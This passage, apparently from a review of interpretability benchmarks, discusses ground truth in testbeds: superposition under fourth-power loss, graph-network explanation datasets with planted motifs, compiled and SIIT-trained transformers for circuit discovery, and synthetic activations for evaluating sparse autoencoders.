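A comment on the 2025 post suggested that penalizing large errors more heavily might produce real computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error.

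A small example shows why the loss matters. Linda and Phil, in a July 2026 post, consider three features, exactly one of which is active at a time with value 1, and a layer of two neurons. If the layer ignores one feature, the squared error is 1 in a third of cases, so the average is 1/3. If it instead stores all three at 120 degrees to each other and scales the read-out by a, the active feature reads a and the other two read −a/2. The squared error is

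(1 − a)² + 2(a/2)²

which is smallest at a = 2/3, where it is also 1/3. Squared error therefore gives training no reason to prefer superposition. With fourth powers, ignoring a feature still costs 1/3, but the shared solution costs only 1/27 at the same a. Linda and Phil have not proved the general case, and they note that training with squared error can still end in superposition by chance.

The same thing happened in the 50-neuron network. When trained with squared error, it learned half the functions and ignored the rest, even without the residual connection. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it had almost equal error on all 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the per-function errors divided by their mean. The naive solution should score about 1, and the squared-error network scored 0.999. For every exponent above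 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, this ratio was below 0.05.

The naive solution's loss was about 28 times that of the new network, but this ratio somewhat overstates the difference because it compares fourth-power losses, which penalize ignored functions most. The evidence about the mechanism is more convincing. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's codeword, the network's largest output was the one for the second input, for every pair with codewords of equal length.

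They also rebuilt the network from their description of it. Given the codewords, they needed only three numbers to specify all its weights, and the rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's. With codewords they designed themselves, the ratio was 1.12. If the description had missed the main mechanism, these copies should have performed much worse.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, provide partial support from outside the group. They trained 400 small networks and measured how evenly each one spread its features over the available dimensions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Networks trained with fourth-power error scored 1.0002, and those trained with squared error scored between 18.6 and 32.3. But random directions also score almost exactly 1, so the measurement confirms that no features are left out but does not show whether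 the network computes anything useful with them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say "likely" in their title, and some details remain unexplained, including part of the variation in weight strength within a codeword. They checked a version ten times larger for evenness but not for codewords. It is also unclear whether the result extends to deeper networks or more realistic functions.

They plan to use the network as a testbed for parameter decomposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey published in September 2026, reports that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a circuit's logic from interference when the interference is known. Anyone who runs that test will first have to decide which decomposition of the output weights counts as correct. One can describe these weights as a single linear map or as 100 separate read-outs, and APD and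 SPD differed on this choice.

### Planted patterns that a network ignores

Even with clean labels, a network may solve a task in a way its designers did not expect. This has caused problems for explanations of *graph neural networks*, which take in nodes joined by edges and repeatedly update each node using information from its neighbours. An explanation method marks the nodes or edges that a prediction depended on.

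The usual testbed is a collection of random graphs with a small pattern attached to each. In one popular dataset, BA2Motif, the pattern is either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a five-node ring, and the network has to classify each graph by which pattern it contains. Testers score an explanation by how well it picks out the pattern.

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues criticized the practice of comparing explanations to a planted ground truth, and built three benchmarks for the paper. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists several ways the comparison can go wrong. The network may not rely on the planted pattern, or it may be a weak predictor that uses a different rationale. Some patterns are so easy to find that picking nodes or edges at random recovers them.

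In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three types of network on four datasets with planted patterns, and all three reached perfect accuracy. They then applied explanation methods to the networks and scored the explanations from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement with the planted pattern). On three of the datasets, even the two better methods scored only 0.70 to 0.81 when explaining one type, the graph echo state network (GESN).

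A network can also tell the two classes apart without recognising either shape. A house has six edges and a ring has five, so a graph with a house has slightly more edges per node on average (2.08 against 2.00), and this average is enough to separate the classes perfectly. Similar shortcuts work on the other two datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues therefore defined a second ground truth, the nodes with more than three edges, and scored the same explanations against it. The table shows some results for the two better methods, integrated gradients (IG) and class activation mapping (CAM). GIN and GC are the other two types of network.

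| Dataset | Network | Method | Score against planted pattern | Score against high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | GESN | IG | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | IG | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| BA2grid | GESN | CAM | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| BA2grid | GC | CAM | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GridHouse | GESN | CAM | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| GridHouse | GC | IG | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The low GESN scores look like a testbed artifact, because the methods apparently gave correct explanations of a network that used the shortcut and were scored as wrong. On BA2Motif, two networks with the same training data and the same perfect accuracy need different ground truths.

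The evidence is less clear for the other networks. On GridHouse, IG's results suggest that GC also used the shortcut, while CAM's agree slightly better with the planted pattern. Fontanesi and colleagues think IG may favour well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no meaningful input. It is also somewhat circular to use explanation methods to find out what a network relies on and then judge the methods by the answer. A direct test would give the networks a ring with an extra edge elsewhere in the graph, so that the shape and the average indicate different classes, and check which class each network predicts.

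A third method, GNNExplainer, often scored close to chance, and Fontanesi and colleagues dropped it before trying the second ground truth. We therefore can't learn much from its low scores on the three ambiguous datasets. But in the fourth dataset, where the colour of a house determines the class, the averages of the two classes overlap completely and the shortcut does not work. On this dataset, GNNExplainer scored 0.52 on the GIN network, while IG and CAM both scored 0.99. Since IG and CAM found the expected pattern, GNNExplainer's failure is probably due to the method itself or to how it was run.

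Planted patterns are not always misleading. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compares scores based on planted patterns with scores based on whether the marked part of a graph is necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated on three datasets. This is encouraging for those datasets, but a different network trained on the same data could still have learned something else.

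### Truth about the data and truth about the model

A statement about the data describes how the labels depend on the inputs, such as "graphs with a house belong to class 1". The designer makes it true by construction. A statement about the model describes what the trained weights do, such as "the network detects houses". The first does not imply the second unless the task has only one solution, and designers easily overlook solutions. Most method claims are about models, so testers need evidence for the second kind of statement. They can get it in several ways without relying on the method under test:

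- **Work out what the trained part has to compute.** The mixing matrix follows from two lines of algebra. Fixed components, residual connections and preprocessing can all change the task that the trained weights face.
- **Look for simpler solutions.** Train a classifier on crude summaries of the input, such as edge counts, and calculate what a network without the supposed structure could achieve. If either does as well as the trained network, good performance is no evidence for the structure.
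- **Vary the suspected cause.** If the network's advantage grows with a nuisance term and disappears without it, the advantage does not come from the intended mechanism.
- **Test on inputs that separate the solutions.** This includes inputs that never occur in training, such as graphs in which the planted shape and the shortcut disagree, or inputs with a different sparsity.
- **Intervene and rebuild.** Swapping codewords showed that they determine which output the network produces, and the three-number copy showed that the description accounts for most of its performance.
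- **Score the planted truth with a measure based on the model.** *GInX-Eval* (2023) compares explanation methods with the planted explanation, its inverse and a random one. If the planted explanation does no better than the random one, the network may not be using it.
- **Repeat the checks for every network.** A result for one architecture or training run may not hold for the next.

If the stated ground truth turns out to be wrong, a tester can sometimes keep the network and correct the ground truth, as Fontanesi and colleagues did. But a tester who picks a new ground truth after seeing the scores can make almost any method look good, so the new one has to pass the same checks before anyone uses it to excuse a method's failure.

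## Compiled transformers and circuit discovery: is the model enough like a trained one?

The ground truth of a compiled model is certain, but the model may not resemble a trained one. Testbed builders have tried to make compiled models resemble trained ones more closely, which has made the ground truth somewhat less certain.

### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position in the text separately, as MLP layers do. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as attention heads do.

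The program that computes what fraction of the letters so far were "x" has three lines. The first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x", this gives:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
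| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To turn this into weights, Tracr first lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and translates each operation separately. The first line becomes an MLP layer that works as a lookup table.

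Tracr compiles the other two lines into an attention head. It gives selected positions a score of 1 and the rest 0, multiplies the scores by 100, and applies softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to one. Because e¹⁰⁰ is so much larger than e⁰, the selected positions split nearly all the weight equally. At the third letter, each of the three letters so far gets a weight of 1/3, so the head outputs (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

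Finally, Tracr arranges the pieces in layers, placing each piece after the ones it depends on. The finished model has four layers, alternating between attention and MLP, and the first and last do nothing.

### A setting that works only on compiled models

Gupta and colleagues consider compiled models unnatural because most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no superposition, and the task uses only a fraction of the activation space. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with compiled models. It recommends these models for testing methods but not for developing them, because the compiled weights differ so much from trained ones in sparsity and matrix rank. Thurnherr and Scheurer assume that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are more careful, and allow that some methods might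 rely on properties that only trained models have.

An early test shows how much this can matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which finds circuits by deleting connections, or edges, from the whole network. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal at each edge with its value on a corrupted input that lacks the pattern under study. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

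Conmy and colleagues also tried replacing the signals with zeros. They scored both versions by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which compares the share of true circuit edges a method keeps with the share of other edges it keeps, over a range of thresholds. A perfect method scores 1.

| Task | Type of model | Corrupted input | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | Compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 |
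| Reversing a list | Compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Python documentation | Trained | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Later year than "1517" | Trained | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | Trained | 0.869 | 0.539 |

The score of 0.200 does not necessarily mean the method did worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between thresholds. A method would score exactly 0.200 if it found a fifth of the edges without a mistake and then found no more until it accepted every edge.

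ACDC recovers both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaces activations with zeros, so the low scores come from the combination of the model and the way the method is run. A plausible reason is that compiled models use some signals that are the same on every input, such as the dimension that is always 1. Swapping in the value from another input leaves these signals unchanged, so ACDC deletes edges that the model needs. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position until they randomised the positional signals in the corrupted inputs. Zeroing also suits compiled models because their unused parts already output zero.

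On the trained models, the order is reversed. A researcher who tuned ACDC on compiled models would choose zeros and do worse on all three language tasks. The comparison is imperfect because people found the circuits treated as correct for the trained models by hand, and Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

### Compression can change the algorithm

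Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to translate between the original dimensions and the smaller set wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and froze the other weights. The training loss penalised any difference from the compiled model in the output and in the activations after each layer.

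The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions, and the unneeded letters disappeared. The position codes overlapped, which shows that compression does produce superposition.

For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model's output was almost always right, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed at about 0.8. The compiled model uses a separate dimension for each position a number could take in the sorted list. The compressed model seems to use a single dimension whose value gives the position. A method that correctly reported this would be marked wrong if it were scored against the original program.

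Compression also leaves much of the unnaturalness in place. Gupta and colleagues point out that it doesn't change the model's structure and that components that were entirely zero stay zero.

### Training a network to follow the circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new transformer and use the compiled model only as a guide. Their method, *strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT), adds together three kinds of pressure. Let b be a base input with correct output y, and s a source input. Write N(b; U ← s) for the network's output on b after replacing the activation of component U with its value on s, and H(b; V ← s) for the same operation on the compiled model. The losses are:

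- **Circuit loss:** the difference between H(b; V ← s) and N(b; V′ ← s), where V′ is the part of the network assigned to play the role of V.
- **Strictness loss:** the difference between y and N(b; U ← s), where U has no assigned role.
- **Behaviour loss:** the difference between y and N(b), with no intervention.

The non-strict version leaves out the second loss, so it never intervenes on components without a role. Suppose the task is to compute 3x + 2 and the network has three components, A, B and C, of which only A has a role. Training could produce a network in which A holds 3x + 2, B and C both hold x, and the output is A + B − C. The answer is always right because B and C cancel, and replacing A with its value on another input has the intended effect. But B also affects the output, even though it is outside the supposed circuit. Replacing B alone changes the answer, which the strictness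 loss would penalise.

SIIT can still miss *backup behaviour*, in which one component takes over when another is disturbed. The original version intervenes on one outside component at a time, so two of them could compensate for each other undetected. A later version, which draws on suggestions by Evan Anders and colleagues, intervenes on a random half of the outside components at once. Gupta and colleagues used it for 69 models they added afterwards, but their comparison of methods uses 16 models trained with the original version.

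### Do the finished models contain the circuits?

Training continued until each of the 16 models agreed with the compiled model in 100 per cent of interventions on the circuit and kept the same answer in 100 per cent of interventions outside it. Gupta and colleagues then measured how often replacing each component's activation changed the answer. In 14 of the models, replacing a component outside the circuit never changed the answer more than 1 per cent of the time, and the highest rate for such a component in any model was 9 per cent. In 11 models, replacing any circuit component changed the answer every time. Networks trained with the non-strict version often had components outside the circuit with large effects.

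In the model whose task is to return its input, at least one component of the official circuit had no measurable effect. A method that correctly left it out would lose points.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of replacement. For outside components, replacing an activation with its average over the dataset (*mean ablation*) gave similar results, but replacing it with zero did not. With zeros, in a model that compares how many opening and closing tokens it has read so far, the median outside component changed the answer 75 per cent of the time, and at least one changed it every time. In the model for the fraction program, the outside component with the largest effect changed the answer 43 per cent of the time.

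Some components outside the circuits matter under zeroing, which might mean that the circuits are not entirely correct. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. SIIT allows an outside component to make a contribution that is constant across inputs. Replacing this contribution with its value on another input, or with its average, changes nothing, while zeroing removes it. Most of the outside components that mattered under zeroing had nearly constant activations, but Gupta and colleagues could not explain the rest.

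Mean-ablating every outside component at once gave more worrying results. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent, and was below 80 per cent on three of them. On the fraction program, accuracy fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original. Allowing an error of 0.25 raises it to 84 per cent, but that is generous for a quantity between 0 and 1.

Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components together can push any network into an abnormal state. But constant contributions can't be the whole explanation, because replacing a constant output with its average changes nothing. Some components outside the circuit must vary and matter as a group, even though each has almost no effect alone. Backup behaviour would produce this pattern. The official circuits are therefore a good guide to the effects of single interventions, but a weaker one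 to what the network can do with everything else removed.

### How the realism tests compare models

Gupta and colleagues made two comparisons between SIIT models and naturally trained transformers, which were trained on the same task with no attempt to control their structure. In the first, they took one weight matrix from each model for the fraction program and compared histograms of the weights, using a measure that is 0 for identical histograms. In the second, they ran ACDC at many thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. They then calculated how closely the results for each kind of model correlated with those for the natural one, and averaged the correlations over five tasks.

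| Model | Difference in weight histogram from natural model | Correlation with natural model after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Non-strict version | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT models are far closer to natural ones than compiled models are. The non-strict models score slightly better still, even though their circuits are wrong. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to mean much, but it shows that a model can look natural without having a reliable ground truth.

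A histogram is also a weak test. Randomly shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but destroy whatever the matrix computed. The ablation test is better because it compares behaviour, but it only covers how the models respond to ACDC. Neither test compares gradients, which the rival methods depend on.

Another comparison suggests that SIIT circuits are unusually tidy. In the indirect object task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary were at the shop, and Mary handed a drink to" with "John". Researchers had identified a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 Small, a trained language model. Intervening on a component of that circuit changed the answer in 2.8 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for other components. The component with the largest effect, an early MLP layer that changed the answer 99.9 per cent of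 the time, was outside the circuit, and Gupta and colleagues left it out of both averages. In the SIIT model for a simplified version of the task, every part of the circuit changed the answer at least 48 per cent of the time, and nothing outside it did so more than 0.1 per cent of the time. The gap is partly due to the SIIT model's design, in which each part of the circuit occupies a whole layer. But GPT-2 also seems to spread the computation over more components, with more redundancy.

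### Five methods on sixteen models

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with two pairs of cheaper methods. *Subnetwork probing* uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the network that keeps its behaviour intact while switching off as much as possible. The original version masks components, and a variant masks edges. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates what ACDC measures. If an edge carries the signal a on the normal input and a′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of swapping them is

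(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the measure of the model's output and the gradient comes from the normal input. This gives a score for every edge at once, without a separate run for each, but it assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate all the way from a to a′.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose L equals a when a is at most 1 and equals 1 otherwise, and the swap replaces a = 3 with a′ = 0. The swap lowers L from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. The *integrated gradients* variant averages the gradient over points between the two values. The gradient is 1 over a third of the range and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is −3, gives the correct effect of −1.

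Conmy and colleagues had found ACDC and subnetwork probing hard to separate. ACDC was slightly ahead on all five tasks in their main comparison, but subnetwork probing was ahead on some of them in other settings, and five tasks are too few to establish small differences. The differences were clearer on the 16 SIIT models. The effect size here is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen task is higher than the other method's on another randomly chosen task, so 0.5 means no difference.

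| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC's advantage over the edge version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but tiny (effect size 0.54). Gupta and colleagues say they used a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but with 16 tasks and this effect size, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published values match a paired test, which checks whether one method consistently beats the other on the same tasks. So the published p-value indicates a fairly consistent advantage but gives little information about its size.

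The main result against subnetwork probing also depends on the scoring. The original version of the method can only keep or drop whole components, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever the method kept both of its ends. This will include edges that aren't in the circuit, however well the method picks components. Most of the gap disappears once the method can choose individual edges, which suggests that the gap comes more from the coarser output than from a failure to find the mechanism.

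### Are the small gradients an artifact?

EAP came last, and the scoring doesn't explain that, because EAP already works on edges. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until both agreement measures reached 100 per cent. They suggest the small gradients could explain the poor results of EAP and subnetwork probing, which, unlike ACDC, both use gradients.

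If they are right, part of the failure is a testbed artifact, because researchers studying ordinary language models rarely work with networks whose predictions are so confident. But small gradients can change how a method ranks edges only if they shrink some scores more than others. If every score shrank by the same factor, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same.

The choice of L may cause that. For the classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran EAP on the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score of the correct answer is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. With p = 0.999 the gradient is −0.001, and with p = 0.9 it is −0.1. EAP averages over inputs, so an input with p = 0.9 can count a hundred times as much as one with p = 0.999. Averaging gradients along the path from the original input to the corrupted one would help, because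 p drops well below 1 somewhere along that path. This fits the much better results of the integrated-gradients version.

This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to keep the models and change L to the difference between the scores of the correct answer and a wrong one, which doesn't flatten out as the model becomes confident. If EAP then did about as well as its variant, the loss would explain the original gap between them. One could also save copies of each network during training and check whether EAP gets worse as the gradients shrink.

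Evidence from outside the testbed suggests that part of the weakness is real. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two situations in which attribution patching overlooks important components of language models. In one, attention is *saturated*, meaning that a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, so a small change has almost no effect even though a large one may have a big effect. In the other, positive and negative effects cancel out. Kramár and colleagues reduced the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly, and the second by randomly dropping parts of the gradient calculation. Saturated attention is the same problem as the flat curve in the example above, and it can occur without training to 100 per cent agreement. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposed a score that flags unreliable estimates and a correction that accounts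 for the curvature of L.

However, Kramár and colleagues also found that plain attribution patching did significantly better than every other method they tried, except their own improved version. This doesn't directly contradict Gupta and colleagues, because Kramár and colleagues measured how efficiently a method finds the components that matter when one actually replaces their activations, while Gupta and colleagues measured whether it recovers a known circuit. But it makes it hard to believe that EAP is as poor in general as it looked on the 16 models.

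### A rerun with a different order

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the same five methods on 16 cases, 15 of them from InterpBench. Their results include three scores. AUROC uses the whole ranking of edges, while average precision depends more on whether the highest-ranked edges are correct. The behaviour gap measures how much the circuits' behaviour differs from the full model's, without using the known answer. The AUROC figures are medians and the others are means.

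| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Behaviour gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

By AUROC, ACDC and the integrated-gradients variant remain at the top, EAP is now a close third, and both versions of subnetwork probing are well behind. EAP's mean AUROC, 0.896, is lower than its median, so it probably did badly on a few cases. EAP also has the largest behaviour gap. The edge version of subnetwork probing nearly matches ACDC on that measure, which makes sense because subnetwork probing looks for any small set of edges that preserves the behaviour, even if that set isn't the official circuit.

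The rerun shows that "EAP performs poorly on InterpBench" is too broad a conclusion, but it doesn't show why EAP did poorly the first time. The set of cases was different and probably included models from the later version of SIIT. For each method, Tan and colleagues also used separate validation cases to choose whether to rank edges by their raw scores or by their absolute values, and how to build a circuit from the ranking. Any of these changes could have helped EAP. ACDC's lead over the component version of subnetwork probing has held up better, although the objection about scoring applies here too.

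Tan and colleagues also checked the benchmark's 84 compiled programs and excluded 48 whose circuits were identical to those of 8 others they kept. They excluded another because the released model was defective. Duplicates are to be expected, since many of the later tasks apply a single function to each number, such as squaring or cubing it, and any such function compiles to an MLP layer. A researcher who treats all the models as independent tests will therefore overestimate the amount of evidence.

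SIIT doesn't always succeed either. When Tan and colleagues used it on 30 further programs from TracrBench, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. They discarded all of these. If they hadn't checked the networks, any method tested on those 21 could have failed for reasons unrelated to the method.

### Newer testbeds and the missing distractions

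Every InterpBench model performs one task. SIIT discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, so a method rarely has to distinguish the circuit from other active components. In a language model, most components do things unrelated to the task being studied. A method could do well on InterpBench by picking out whatever responds to changes in the input, but this would work much less well on a model that performs many tasks.

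That is a particular concern for methods that learn from the testbed. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on known circuits and used it to predict circuits in unseen models, with a median AUROC of about 0.95. Its inputs include each component's activations on normal and corrupted text. If components outside the circuit have almost the same activations on both, the network could learn to recognise this side effect of SIIT. Tan and colleagues kept related programs out of the test set, which rules out simple memorisation, but every model they used was trained with SIIT. They limit their conclusions to such models and recommend trying larger, real ones next.

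Gupta and colleagues suggested models with several circuits as a next step. In a 2024 post, Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso addressed the related problem of building benchmarks with known circuits and *polysemantic* components, which serve more than one purpose. Such a benchmark would be a fairer test of whether a method can separate one circuit from another, but it would need the same checks on components outside a circuit, and probably stricter ones, because those components may belong to another circuit.

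Another successor, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), adds descriptions of 163 components to 84 InterpBench circuits to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. It probably inherits InterpBench's duplicate circuits, although two models with the same circuit can still perform different functions and so need different explanations.

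In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) consider InterpBench's tasks relatively simple because people designed the circuits, and they compare methods over a range of tasks and models. For ordinary language models they have no known circuit to score against, so they measure how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour. One of their measures is the behaviour gap in Tan and colleagues' table. EAP ranks last of the five methods by that measure but third by AUROC against the known circuits.

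## Synthetic features and sparse autoencoders: independence, correlation, hierarchy and overlap

Circuit methods need a whole network, but researchers can test SAEs on synthetic activations, so they don't have to check whether training gave the testbed the intended structure. The generated activations may still differ from a language model's in a way that determines the result.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

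An SAE decides which latents are active in a single step. For each latent, it takes the inner product of the activation with a reading direction, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero if it is too small. This recovers the true features only if the data meet several conditions:

- Each feature is a direction, and the activation is a sum of the active ones.
- Only a few features are active at a time.
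- The directions overlap so little that one inner product can reveal whether a feature is active.
- The sparsest accurate description of the activations is the one that uses the true features.

A handful of independent features easily meets all of these conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that earlier toy experiments often had fewer than ten features. With so few features, there is little overlap, every feature appears often in training, and the researcher can give the SAE exactly as many latents as features. Sparse independent features also rarely appear together, so the SAE gains little by merging two of them. An SAE that passes such a test may still fail once features depend on each other.

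### Features that come in pairs

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests SAEs on data inspired by coloured shapes. Each sample has one of two colours and one of two shapes, and the four combinations are equally common. A tiny network compresses these four features into two dimensions. It stores the two colours in opposite directions along one axis, and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned latents for combinations, such as "red square", instead of separate latents for "red" and "square".

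There are four features and four combinations, so an SAE with four latents can represent either set. The training penalty is lower for the combinations, for the same reason that it was lower when the two "x" variables in the compiled model were merged. At strength 1, the penalty for a red square is 1.41 with a single "red square" latent and 2 with two separate latents.

According to the post, the combinations may be the more natural description of this data, since no colour appears without a shape. That would make the failure a testbed artifact. A second version of the data addressed this by including only one feature in 75 per cent of samples. SAEs then found the true features more often, but still not reliably.

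The post blames the penalty, but the penalty can't explain the failures in the second version. An SAE that has only combination latents must build "red" from "red square" and "red circle" at strength 0.71 each, which again costs 1.41. A "red" latent costs 1. The average costs are therefore

true features: 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25

combinations: 0.25 × 1.41 + 0.75 × 1.41 = 1.41

Once more than about 59 per cent of samples contain a single feature, learning the true features gives a lower loss than learning combinations of them. An SAE that still learns combinations at 75 per cent has probably got stuck in a poor solution during training. Penalising overlap between latents didn't help, because the four combinations are at the same angles to each other as the four true features.

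The example may also be unusually hard. With ten colours and ten shapes there would be 20 features but 100 combinations, so an SAE with 20 latents could not give each combination its own latent. According to the post, SAEs should find the true features once each combination is rare.

### Absorption and hedging

Many concepts form hierarchies. Every golden retriever is a dog, so a "golden retriever" feature should be active only when "dog" is. Suppose 10 of 100 samples contain a dog, and 2 of those 10 contain a golden retriever. With one latent per feature, the latents' activations sum to 10 + 2 = 12. An SAE can lower this sum by putting both directions into the "golden retriever" latent and switching the "dog" latent off for those two samples. The sum is then 8 + 2 × 1.41, or about 10.8, and the reconstruction is just as good.

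This is called *feature absorption*. The "dog" latent now misses the golden retrievers, which are a fifth of all dogs, so anyone who reads it as a dog detector will be wrong about them. Pressure towards sparsity causes absorption, so it can happen even when the SAE has enough latents for every feature.

*Feature hedging* comes from training an SAE to reconstruct accurately with too few latents. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "dog" but none for "brown", half of all dogs are brown, and nothing else is brown. If the latent points purely along "dog", the SAE's error is 1 on every brown dog, so the average squared error over dogs is 0.5. If the SAE adds half of "brown" to the latent, its error is 0.5 on every dog, and the average squared error falls to 0.25. The latent's cosine similarity with "dog" drops to 0.89.

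Setting the target number of active latents too low has a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that this causes an SAE to mix correlated features. Researchers often treat the target as a free choice, so a score from a single setting may reflect that choice more than the method.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

SynthSAEBench combines these difficulties at a much larger scale. It produces each activation as follows:

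1. The feature directions stay the same throughout. There are 16,384 of them in 768 dimensions, chosen at random and then pushed slightly apart. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
2. The generator draws a number from a bell curve for every feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give each feature its own firing rate, and the numbers for different features are slightly correlated. The rates follow a version of Zipf's law, with a few common features and many rare ones, from 0.4 down to 0.0005.
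3. It then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each feature has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
4. Each active feature gets a strength, with an average between 4 and 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
5. Finally, the generator multiplies each active direction by its strength, adds them all up, and adds a fixed offset.

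On average, 34 features are active in a sample. The generator adjusts the rates in advance to make up for children that the hierarchy switches off.

With the benchmark's settings, the random correlations are weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction between the numbers for two features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried stronger settings, but their procedure scales the correlations back if they get too large, which would keep the typical value below about 0.08. With these stronger settings, variance explained rose for most designs and the accuracy of the latents fell slightly. They suspect that the hierarchy and overlap mask the effect of correlation. The benchmark is therefore a demanding test of hierarchy but not of strong correlation between features outside a tree.

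### What five designs scored

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, with 4,096 latents and between 15 and 45 of them active on average. The standard design penalizes the total strength of its latents. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest values in each batch of samples. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the activation from its first 128 latents alone, then from its first 512, and so on, which encourages it to put common, general features first. A matching pursuit SAE finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder.

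They measured directions and firing separately. For directions, they paired each latent with a different true feature to maximize total cosine similarity, then averaged the similarity over the pairs, which they call MCC. For firing, they treated each latent as a detector of its closest feature and calculated F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches.

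Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best but scored poorly on both measures. Allowing more active latents made every design detect more of a feature's firings but also produce more false positives.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether a low F1 could mean that the overlap makes firing impossible to detect. They trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the correct answers as labels. These supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear probe can extract the information from the activations.

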